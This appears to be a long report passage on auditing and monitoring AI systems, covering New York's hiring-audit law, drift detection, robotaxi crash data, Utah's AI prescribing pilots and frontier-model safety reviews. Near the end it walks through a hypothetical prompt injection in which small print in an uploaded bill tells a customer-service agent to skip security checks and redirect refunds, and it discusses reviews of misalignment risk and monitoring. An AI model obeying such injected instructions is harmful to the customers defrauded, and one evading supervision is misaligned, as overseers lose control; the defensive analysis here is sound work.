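New York State's comptroller, the state's chief auditor, then examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. State auditors found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department also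 handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations itself, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, the department has more money and staff and enforces the city's laws more aggressively. This is a reason to expect more checks on hiring tools, but it describes the agency as a whole and doesn't show that those checks have increased. Neither the comptroller's audit nor Wright's study measured whether the law had reduced discrimination.

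Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned them from using it in a discriminatory way (National Law Review, 2026). Banning discriminatory results avoids the problem of an audit with no pass mark, but someone still has to detect the discrimination.

### When a ratio is mostly noise

Impact ratios are unreliable for small groups. Suppose every applicant has a 20% chance of being selected, regardless of group. In a group of 20 applicants, the tool will select three or fewer about 41% of the time, which puts the ratio below 0.8 by chance. With ten groups of that size, at least one false alarm is almost certain. In a group of 400, the false alarm rate falls to about 2%. The test can also miss real bias in small groups. If the tool halved the chances of applicants in a group of 20, the ratio would still be at least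 0.8 about 13% of the time.

Small groups can distort everyone else's results too, because each group's selection rate is compared with that of the group with the highest rate. If two of five applicants from one group are selected, its rate is 40%, and a large group with a rate of 20% then has a ratio of 0.5. New York's rules let auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data from the ratios. This prevents such distortions, but the audit then doesn't test for bias against applicants in those groups.

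A vendor can pool data from all the employers that use its tool, which the city permits under some conditions. Pooling makes the groups larger, but it can hide a problem caused by one employer's settings or job advertisements. Missing data also make bias harder to measure, because many applicants decline to state their race and auditors under Local Law 144 may not infer it, although doing so is normal practice in lending. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the problems they met when building software for these audits. An audit should at least report the margin of error beside each ratio.

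The measure for tools that give scores has a separate fault. Auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 in each group score above the median, so the ratio of group B's share to group A's is 1.0. If the employer interviews the top 100 and 80 of those are from group A, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued before the law took effect that a comparison at the median can't reliably detect bias elsewhere in the range. Using the employer's real cut-off would fix most of this problem.

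### Changing the name on the application

When there are too few real applicants to test for bias, testers can make up as many as they need. In a correspondence experiment, they submit the same application under names that suggest different races or sexes, so any gap in the results must come from the name.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, tested language models on real applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district and found moderate differences by race and gender. A larger experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025, had five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher and Black men lower than other equally qualified candidates. The team estimated that these differences could change a candidate's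 chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

A three-point drop in the selection rate matters more when the employer is more selective. A drop from 50% to 47% of applicants gives a ratio of 0.94, while a drop from 10% to 7% gives 0.7.

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that rank CVs by how closely the text matches a job description. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%. These percentages show how often there was a statistically significant difference, not how large it was. The preference for men is the reverse of what An's team found. In a 2025 experiment, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that prompts which had removed bias in simple tests stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour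 of Black and female candidates.

All of these models are out of date, so the results are a poor guide to what a current one will do. The disagreement between them is more useful, because it shows that the direction of bias varied with the model and the wording around it. An employer should therefore test its own tool with its own prompt and job advertisements, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

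Changing the names on CVs can't detect every unfair criterion. A tool that marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment will give Emily and James the same score if their CVs are identical, but it will reject more women, because more women take time off to raise children. Employers also need to calculate a selection ratio from real applicants, which would show the difference in rejections.

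### A number or a fair process

Critics object that a good score on a bias audit doesn't show that a hiring process is fair. A lottery would score close to 1.0 for every large group, but it would be useless for finding a good nurse. The audit also covers only the groups in the law, which leaves out age and disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules leave much of the choice of evidence to the auditor and don't settle whether the auditor tests the tool alone or the whole decision it feeds into. An auditor who tests only the tool could pass it with a ratio of 0.9, even if recruiters favour men among its top candidates and bring the final ratio down to 0.6.

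One response is to widen the audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits for Local Law 144 that also examine how the organisation governs the tool and assesses the risks. These additions could reveal that an employer never checks what recruiters do with the scores. But they rely more on documents and the auditor's judgement, and an organisation can have excellent paperwork for a bad tool, as the Nimrod safety case showed.

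The stronger case for the impact ratio is that it is inexpensive to calculate, outsiders can compare it, and a bad one is hard to explain away. It can't establish that a process is fair, but it can show which processes need closer examination. That only helps if a bad result leads to action, which Local Law 144 doesn't require. Under Title VII, by contrast, an employer who is sued over a large gap in selection rates must show that the practice is job-related. A city could add a similar step to its audit law by requiring employers below a set ratio to publish their evidence that the score predicts performance at work.

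Large employers should do more testing than small ones. A retailer that screens 200,000 applicants a year has enough data to calculate meaningful impact ratios for most groups, and any faults in its tool affect many people. It can also pay for a study of whether high scorers become better employees. A dental practice hiring one receptionist from 30 applicants would learn almost nothing from its own ratios. It should ask the vendor for pooled results with margins of error, and spend an afternoon changing the names on a few dozen old CVs to see whether the tool's scores change.

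## What monitoring of deployed systems detects

A hiring tool that passes its yearly bias audit in January can start rejecting more women in March, after the vendor updates the model. The next audit is ten months away. An employer that monitors the tool can find such a change sooner, but how much sooner depends on what the employer measures and how many cases it checks.

### Five places to look

An organisation can monitor a system's inputs and outputs, how often people override it, what happens afterwards, and the problems people report. The table applies this to the emergency triage software discussed earlier.

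| Layer | What the hospital could track | When the data arrive | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages and symptoms; missing readings | At once | A new mix of patients may do no harm |
| Outputs | Share of patients marked urgent | At once | The share should rise in a bad flu week |
| Human overrides | Share of rankings that nurses change | Within hours | The share also falls if nurses stop checking |
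| Outcomes | Patients who got worse while waiting; doctors' reviews of past cases | Days to weeks | Staff may have prevented the harm |
| Complaints and incidents | Reports from patients and staff | Days to months | Nobody reports an error that nobody recognises |

The quick layers give only indirect evidence of whether decisions are right. Direct evidence requires someone to establish the correct answers, and Rao and colleagues cite research that describes these as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is in use. They also found that participants in NIST's workshops raised a wider range of problems with monitoring how people interact with AI than with any other kind of monitoring.

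Override rates can fall for different reasons. If nurses at a hospital overrode 6% of the software's rankings in January and 3% in June, the software may have improved, or the nurses may have started to trust it too much. The hospital would need to review some of the unchanged rankings to find out which.

### Measuring drift

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether the people applying for credit still resemble those on whom a scoring model was built. The analyst sorts cases into bands, works out each band's share of the old and new data, and adds up one term per band:

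*PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)*

Suppose half the triage hospital's patients used to be over 65. A nearby clinic for older people closes, and the share over 65 rises to 70%. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.20 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.50) plus −0.20 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.50), which is 0.067 + 0.102, or about 0.17. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.17 is worth investigating.

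These cut-offs have no link to harm. If the software errs on 1% of younger patients and 3% of older ones, the shift raises its overall error rate only from 2% to 2.4%. If it is equally accurate for both groups, the shift leaves the error rate unchanged. But if the share of arrivals with a dangerous new virus triples from 1% to 3%, the PSI is only 0.02.

Small samples cause false alarms. With ten bands and 100 recent patients, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, and about a third of such samples exceed 0.1 even when nothing has changed. The index also can't detect a change in what the inputs predict. If a mild cough becomes an early sign of something serious, the share of patients with a cough may stay the same while the software's rankings get worse.

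In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Ali Kore and colleagues tested drift detectors on chest X-rays from before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. They found that detection depended heavily on sample size, and that tracking a model's accuracy was a poor way to notice changes in its inputs. A hospital therefore needs to monitor inputs and accuracy separately.

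The pandemic also disrupted the Epic sepsis model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% in early 2020 while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Anyone counting alerts would have noticed this within days, but couldn't have told from the count how many of the extra alerts were correct, because Covid-19 patients were very ill. The University of Michigan's hospital judged that too many were spurious and switched the alerts off in April 2020.

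### Control charts

A control chart helps staff decide whether a change is large enough to investigate. Factories have used such charts since the 1920s. The user plots a measure at regular intervals and draws limits around its normal level, usually three standard deviations away. For a share of errors, the upper limit is:

*p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

Here *p* is the normal error rate and *n* is the number of cases checked each time. If doctors check 350 triage decisions a week and normally find errors in 2%, they should expect about seven errors. The upper limit is 4.2%, so the chart raises an alarm at 15 errors.

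When nothing is wrong, chance alone will produce 15 or more errors in a week once every three or four years. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the chart has about a 43% chance of raising an alarm each week, so detection takes a little over two weeks on average.

Small, lasting changes are easier to see on a cumulative sum chart. Each day, the hospital subtracts a reference value, say 1.5 errors in 50 cases, from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. At a 2% error rate, the total keeps returning to zero. At 4%, it climbs by about half an error a day until it passes the alarm limit, even though no single day looks unusual.

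An alarm is useful only if somebody knows what to do next. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that organisations often have no plan for responding to an anomaly. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a deployed model needs correcting quickly, which usually leaves no time to retrain it fully. The hospital should therefore decide in advance when to go back to an earlier version of the model or to ranking by nurses alone.

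### What slow checking costs

Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, using a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of cases it has to check is:

*n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) ÷ 0.02]² ≈ 390*

That takes about eight days at 50 checks a day, or about eight weeks at 50 checks a week. If the software handles 200 patients a day, the higher error rate causes four extra errors a day, or about 30 in eight days and more than 200 in eight weeks.

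The right checking rate depends on what those errors cost. In the earlier example, nurses caught half of the triage errors and each missed one cost €20,000 on average, so four extra errors a day cost €40,000. In the mail room, staff caught 90% of the errors and each missed one cost €5, so four extra errors a day cost €2. Suppose each system has one such rise a year, and that checking a decision costs €10 in triage and €1 in the mail room. The total cost of checking and waiting is lowest when:

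*checks per day = √(cases needed × extra loss per day ÷ (365 × cost per check))*

This gives about 65 checks a day for triage and about ten a week for mail. The best checking rate grows with the square root of the harm, so quadrupling the harm only doubles the rate. At the best rate, the hospital spends as much on checking over the year as it loses while waiting to detect the rise.

Alarm limits should vary in the same way. If the hospital lowers its weekly limit from 15 errors to 13, it will have a false alarm about every nine months instead of every few years, but its chance of catching a doubled error rate in any one week will rise from 43% to about 64%. A week's delay costs €280,000 in triage, so the lower limit is worth an occasional wasted investigation. In the mail room a week's delay costs €14, so the higher limit is better.

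This approach fails when the acceptable error rate is very low. Detecting a rise from the hospital's 0.02% limit to 0.04% takes roughly 40,000 checked cases. Even if doctors reviewed all 200 patients every day, they would need more than six months. The hospital should therefore investigate every such error it finds instead of waiting for a statistically significant rise, and rely on tests before each update and on fixed safety rules.

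### When a good warning system looks bad

Outcome data can also mislead because people act on a system's warnings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care. A warning system flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100. Its sensitivity is 60%, and 40% of its warnings are correct.

Nurses respond to the alerts and prevent half of those 60 deteriorations. The records now contain 70 patients who deteriorated, 30 of whom the system had flagged. Its sensitivity appears to have fallen to 43%, and only 20% of its alerts appear correct. If the nurses had prevented all 60, every alert would look false.

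| | Nobody acts on alerts | Nurses prevent half |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 70 |
| Of these, flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Alerts that look right | 40% | 20% |

A manager who looks only at accuracy might switch the system off when it is helping most. Retraining can be worse, because a model that learns from the records of successfully treated patients will treat the patterns that led to their treatment as signs of low risk. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes this problem.

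The error can also run the other way, as when a sepsis alert prompts the tests that count towards a diagnosis.

The best remedy is a comparison group, such as the wards still waiting for the alerts in a staged rollout. The hospital can also measure the model's accuracy on those wards, because nobody there acts on its warnings. After rollout, it could hide alerts for a small random share of patients, but that becomes hard to justify once good evidence shows that the alerts save lives. A bank can more easily find out whether refused applicants would have repaid, by making small loans to a few of them at random and treating the losses as the cost of the information.

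### Driverless-car crash records

Driverless taxis have some of the most detailed monitoring data of any AI system. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
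|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The results include crashes that were another driver's fault.

An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

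To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed hundreds of duplicate reports, along with incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had taken place. That left 736 crashes across all companies. They then judged which of these an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted an airbag deployment, for example, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. Only 22% qualified, including 64 crashes in about 50 million miles of driving by Waymo cars without a human driver.

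#### Disputes over the benchmark

The two analyses disagree most about Austin, where IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers and Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes, but IIHS had relatively little data for that city. Among the three larger markets, they disagree most about San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes than for human drivers and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Phoenix, IIHS found 76% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 71% fewer injury crashes. The studies count different crashes over different periods. Waymo's injury rates are fairly similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but its human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so most of the difference between the two cities in Waymo's results comes from the benchmark. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026)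 suggests that the low IIHS figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police.

Under-reporting by human drivers is a second source of dispute. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that it assumes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be smaller, at about 74%.

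How dangerous a company's fleet appears depends on which national crash rate an analyst compares it with. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so comparing it with the first rate makes an average fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

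Streetsblog USA also objects that the average human driver is too low a standard. That average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring how its cars affect current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both comparisons are useful. A city deciding whether to allow more robotaxis should compare them with the traffic they would replace, while a regulator deciding whether a particular crash was avoidable should ask what an attentive driver would have done.

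The evidence for fewer injuries is strong, but a comparison of deaths alone would still be very uncertain. At the national rate used in the RAND calculation discussed earlier, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo also combines deaths with serious injuries.

The figures also apply only to Waymo. IIHS counted 50 comparable crashes involving Cruise cars and ten involving those of Zoox, another robotaxi company. Neither company published its driverless mileage, so their crash rates can't be compared with that of human drivers, who have about four such crashes per million miles. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

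### Recalls and reports of faulty medical devices

Reports about medical devices also lack a denominator, and they are harder to interpret because software can make a wrong diagnosis without anyone noticing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Tinglong Dai and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA with the agency's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

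The early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that soon appeared in use. The other 890 devices were not necessarily sound, since a device may have no recalls simply because few hospitals use it or nobody checks its results. The recall study discussed earlier found that devices that include hardware are recalled much more often than software alone, perhaps partly because a broken scanner is easier to notice than a missed tumour.

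The FDA also collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports on devices with AI and judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events (25%). Another 148 reports (34%) contained too little information to tell. Reports would be much more useful if they gave the software version, the input, the output and what the clinician did next.

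### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

Utah has linked the amount of monitoring an AI system receives to how the system has performed in use. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne creams and gels to adults through an app. Patients upload photographs and answer questions about their health. The AI can choose only from approved treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills.

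ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

Sources differ on when the second stage ends. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, writes that it covers the first 500 prescriptions. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that it covers roughly the next 500 patients, so it would end at about the 600th patient.

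By the rule of three, 100 cases without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%, and 500 would show that it is below about 0.6%. Another 100 cases would lower the limit only to 0.5%. These limits hold only if the company doesn't change the system in the meantime and reviewers notice every error. It is doubtful that reviewers would notice every error in the first stage if physicians see the AI's choice before making their own.

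The result also depends on what counts as an error. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of 100 cases in a row without a disagreement would be under 2%. Many disagreements may be harmless, such as preferring one cream to another. The company and the state therefore need separate limits for trivial disagreements and for dangerous mistakes, such as prescribing a drug that a pregnant patient should avoid.

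The final stage has the least statistical power. If physicians checked 50 cases a week, they would need about eight weeks to detect a rise in errors from 2% to 4%. That wait would not be acceptable for chest pain, but it seems acceptable for mild acne, since most mistakes would cause irritation or delay and the company can refer patients to a clinician through weekly check-ins.

Utah used larger samples in an earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for drugs that patients already take. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and a random sample of about 10% once the AI was prescribing on its own. If all 250 were correct, the error rate for that class would be below about 1.2%. Counting each class separately is sensible because an AI that renews allergy tablets correctly may still make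 mistakes with blood-pressure drugs. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also describes a middle stage, in which physicians review the next 1,000 patients' cases after the renewals are issued.

TechTarget reports that in the first results from Utah's pilot of Doctronic's prescription refill AI, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers mostly agreed with its recommendations. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has started an independent review, which will be better evidence.

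Critics of AI prescribing want more than monitoring. Sunil cites experts, including Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, who think such systems should meet standards comparable to those for doctors. Utah's stages resemble a doctor's supervised practice, but they include no equivalent of the exams doctors take first. Nolla told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases in advance, but an outside examination would be more convincing. Utah also can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, questions whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review.

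### What incident counts leave out

Most AI systems have no physician reviewing their decisions, so outsiders often learn of failures only through incident reports. The number of reports depends on three things:

*reports = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures reported*

If reports about a chatbot rise from 20 to 60 in a year, the count alone doesn't show whether three times as many people are using it, it is failing three times as often, or a news story has made people more likely to report failures. A participant in NIST's workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". Rao and colleagues also cite research showing that each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, so adding their counts wouldn't help.

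A change in reporting rules can look like a change in safety. Until 2025, driverless-car companies had to report a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The federal order requiring these reports now has a higher damage threshold, so the number of reported minor crashes could fall even if the cars drive as before.

Comparing two sources of error reports can give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the triage hospital finds 40 serious errors through staff reports and 30 through a separate review of records, and 12 errors appear in both. The review found 12 of the 40 reported errors, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all serious errors, the total is about 30 ÷ 0.30, or 100. The hospital knows of 58, so it has probably missed about 42. The estimate will be too low if the same obvious errors tend to appear in both sources.

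People also have reasons not to report incidents. A nurse may fear blame, and a company may fear lawsuits or lost sales. Legal reporting deadlines help only after the company knows about the incident. Regulators could reduce the incentive to avoid looking for errors by requiring companies to publish how often people use a system and how many cases they checked. A company that found 20 errors in 10,000 checked cases would then look better than one that reported no errors because it checked no cases.

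### Privacy and who pays

Investigating a failure often requires records that privacy rules protect. To learn why a therapy chatbot gave dangerous advice, an investigator may have to read a conversation about a person's illness or marriage. Even with the name removed, the time and details of the conversation can still identify the person. Counting problems by topic protects privacy better but can hide the unusual sequence of messages that caused the harm.

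Utah's arrangement is a reasonable compromise. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from selling patients' data but lets it share individual records with state-vetted auditors if it first removes identifying details. According to KSL, Nolla also tells the state each month how many patients it has treated and what happened to them. The state therefore has a count of uses, which is missing for most driverless cars and medical devices.

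The same agreement makes Nolla responsible for monitoring and prevents it from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. This gives the company a financial reason to find errors, but checking is expensive relative to the app's price. If a physician's review cost $5, reviewing one case would use up the $4.99 subscription fee. Participants in NIST's workshops said more generally that customers may be unwilling to pay extra for monitoring, which leaves developers little reason to build it.

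No single organisation can do all the monitoring. The provider can see faults that appear at many sites and can afford to build the tools once for all of them, but the hospital or bank using the system knows the outcomes. A sensible division is for the provider to pay for drift measures, logs and alarms and include their cost in the price, while the user pays to check a sample of its own cases. Where most of the harm would fall on other people, such as rejected loan applicants, neither has enough reason to spend the money, so regulators should set a minimum share of cases to be checked.

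## Testing general-purpose models whose uses are not fixed

The tests described so far are designed for a specific job, such as grading essays or ranking patients, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no single job to test for. One customer may use the model to draft emails and another to run their own computer systems, and some users will want to use it to cause harm.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary risk management is difficult when a model's uses are not fixed. Under risk management standards, an organisation should begin by defining what its system is for, who will use it and where its boundaries lie. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, it must also consider unintended uses, but most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically. The boundaries are unclear too,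 because one company may develop a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product. There is no standard way to list these dependencies or divide the responsibilities, so faults can go unnoticed where one company's work connects to another's.

### Who tests what

Usually, the provider tests what the model could do regardless of who uses it, and the deployer tests its own application. A provider might check whether the model can find unknown flaws in software, help someone make a biological weapon or evade human supervision. Most deployers lack the expertise for such tests, and it would be wasteful for thousands of them to repeat the same ones. Application testing falls to the deployer because only the deployer knows its customers, records and rules.

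Suppose a broadband company builds a customer-service agent on a model it buys from a large developer. The agent answers questions, reads bills that customers upload, and can change the bank account that receives a customer's refunds. In the developer's tests, the model resisted 99% of malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The broadband company ran the agent on 500 ordinary conversations and found the answers good. (The figures are invented.)

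Then someone who has broken into a customer's online account uploads a photograph of a bill. Small print in the photograph instructs the agent to skip its security questions and send refunds to a new bank account. The developer had tested the model against attacks hidden in web pages but not in photographs, and didn't know that the agent could change bank details. The company had tested the agent only with honest customers. If one conversation in 200 contains such an attack and 1% of attacks succeed, the agent will let through about two attacks in a month of 40,000 conversations. If attacks in photographs succeed ten times as often as those in web pages, it will let through about 20.

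| | Model developer | Broadband company |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows | How it trained the model, and what the model can do | What the agent can access and change, and what customers ask |
| What it tests | Dangerous abilities; resistance to common attacks | Correct answers; compliance with company rules |
| What it is likely to miss | The effect of an attack on this company's accounts | Attacks that ordinary conversations don't contain |

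The company could close much of this gap by connecting the agent to dummy accounts and planting hidden instructions in 300 uploaded bills. If none of the attacks worked, the rule of three would put the success rate for that kind of attack below about 1%. A fixed rule outside the model would help more, such as requiring a code from the customer's phone before any change of bank details. As the OCC advises banks, the agent's power to act matters more here than its sophistication. The company also needs the developer to warn it before changing the model, because an update could invalidate both sets of tests.

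The EU AI Act requires the developer to tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do. The agent is not a high-risk system, though, so the company's main duty under the Act is to tell customers they are talking to a machine. The Act doesn't require anyone to test the agent and the model together.

### Letting capability set the depth

Developers of frontier models have no intended use to judge by, so they mostly scale their precautions to what a model can do. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A threshold might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. A model that reaches it would need better protection against theft and stricter filters on what users can ask.

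Ziosi and colleagues contrast capability thresholds with the limits that older industries set on harm itself. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A capability threshold shows that harm is possible but not how likely it is. If one developer offers a model only to vetted laboratories and another lets anyone download an equally capable one, both models cross the same threshold, but the second is much more likely to reach someone dangerous.

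Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. As with medical devices that are compared only with their predecessors, small increases in risk can add up. If each new model adds 5% to the risk of the one before, ten releases will raise it by 63%.

Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons in its August *Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that the third version of the company's framework dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change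 as necessary for flexibility. Thresholds need revising as knowledge improves, but a company isn't firmly bound by them if it can revise them under commercial pressure.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, calls for more extensive evaluations depending on the results of "lighter-touch" ones, as Mougan and colleagues note. The fuller evaluations must target specific risk scenarios, be scientifically rigorous and match the model's expected use. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives providers of the most advanced models a recognised way to show that they meet the AI Act's duty to evaluate serious, large-scale risks.

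Moving from lighter to fuller evaluations requires a harder test, and for the most capable models there may not be one. The research organisation METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, but the tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research are also saturated.

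### American laws and the White House accord

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first to require yearly independent audits. The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported the accord's first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

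| | Who is covered | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
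| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | By 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

None of these rules covers the broadband company. California and New York also don't specify which tests a developer must run. They require it to publish a framework and can penalise it for breaking its promises, so a cautious company that promises a lot risks more penalties than one that promises little. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

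Independent audits should help, depending on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework would pass a developer that followed a weak one. Under the accord, companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are ready, so the auditors may at first have little to check against.

### What an outside reviewer could conclude

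Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a developer's evidence of safety even when they agree with its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

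Limited capabilities become a weaker reason for reassurance as models improve. If a model is safe because it can't carry out a complicated attack, developers need a new argument for the safety of a more capable one. The August report had already raised Anthropic's rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is.

The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

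METR had more access for its work on automated research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that it did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So two careful organisations can disagree about whether a model has reached the level that is supposed to trigger action.

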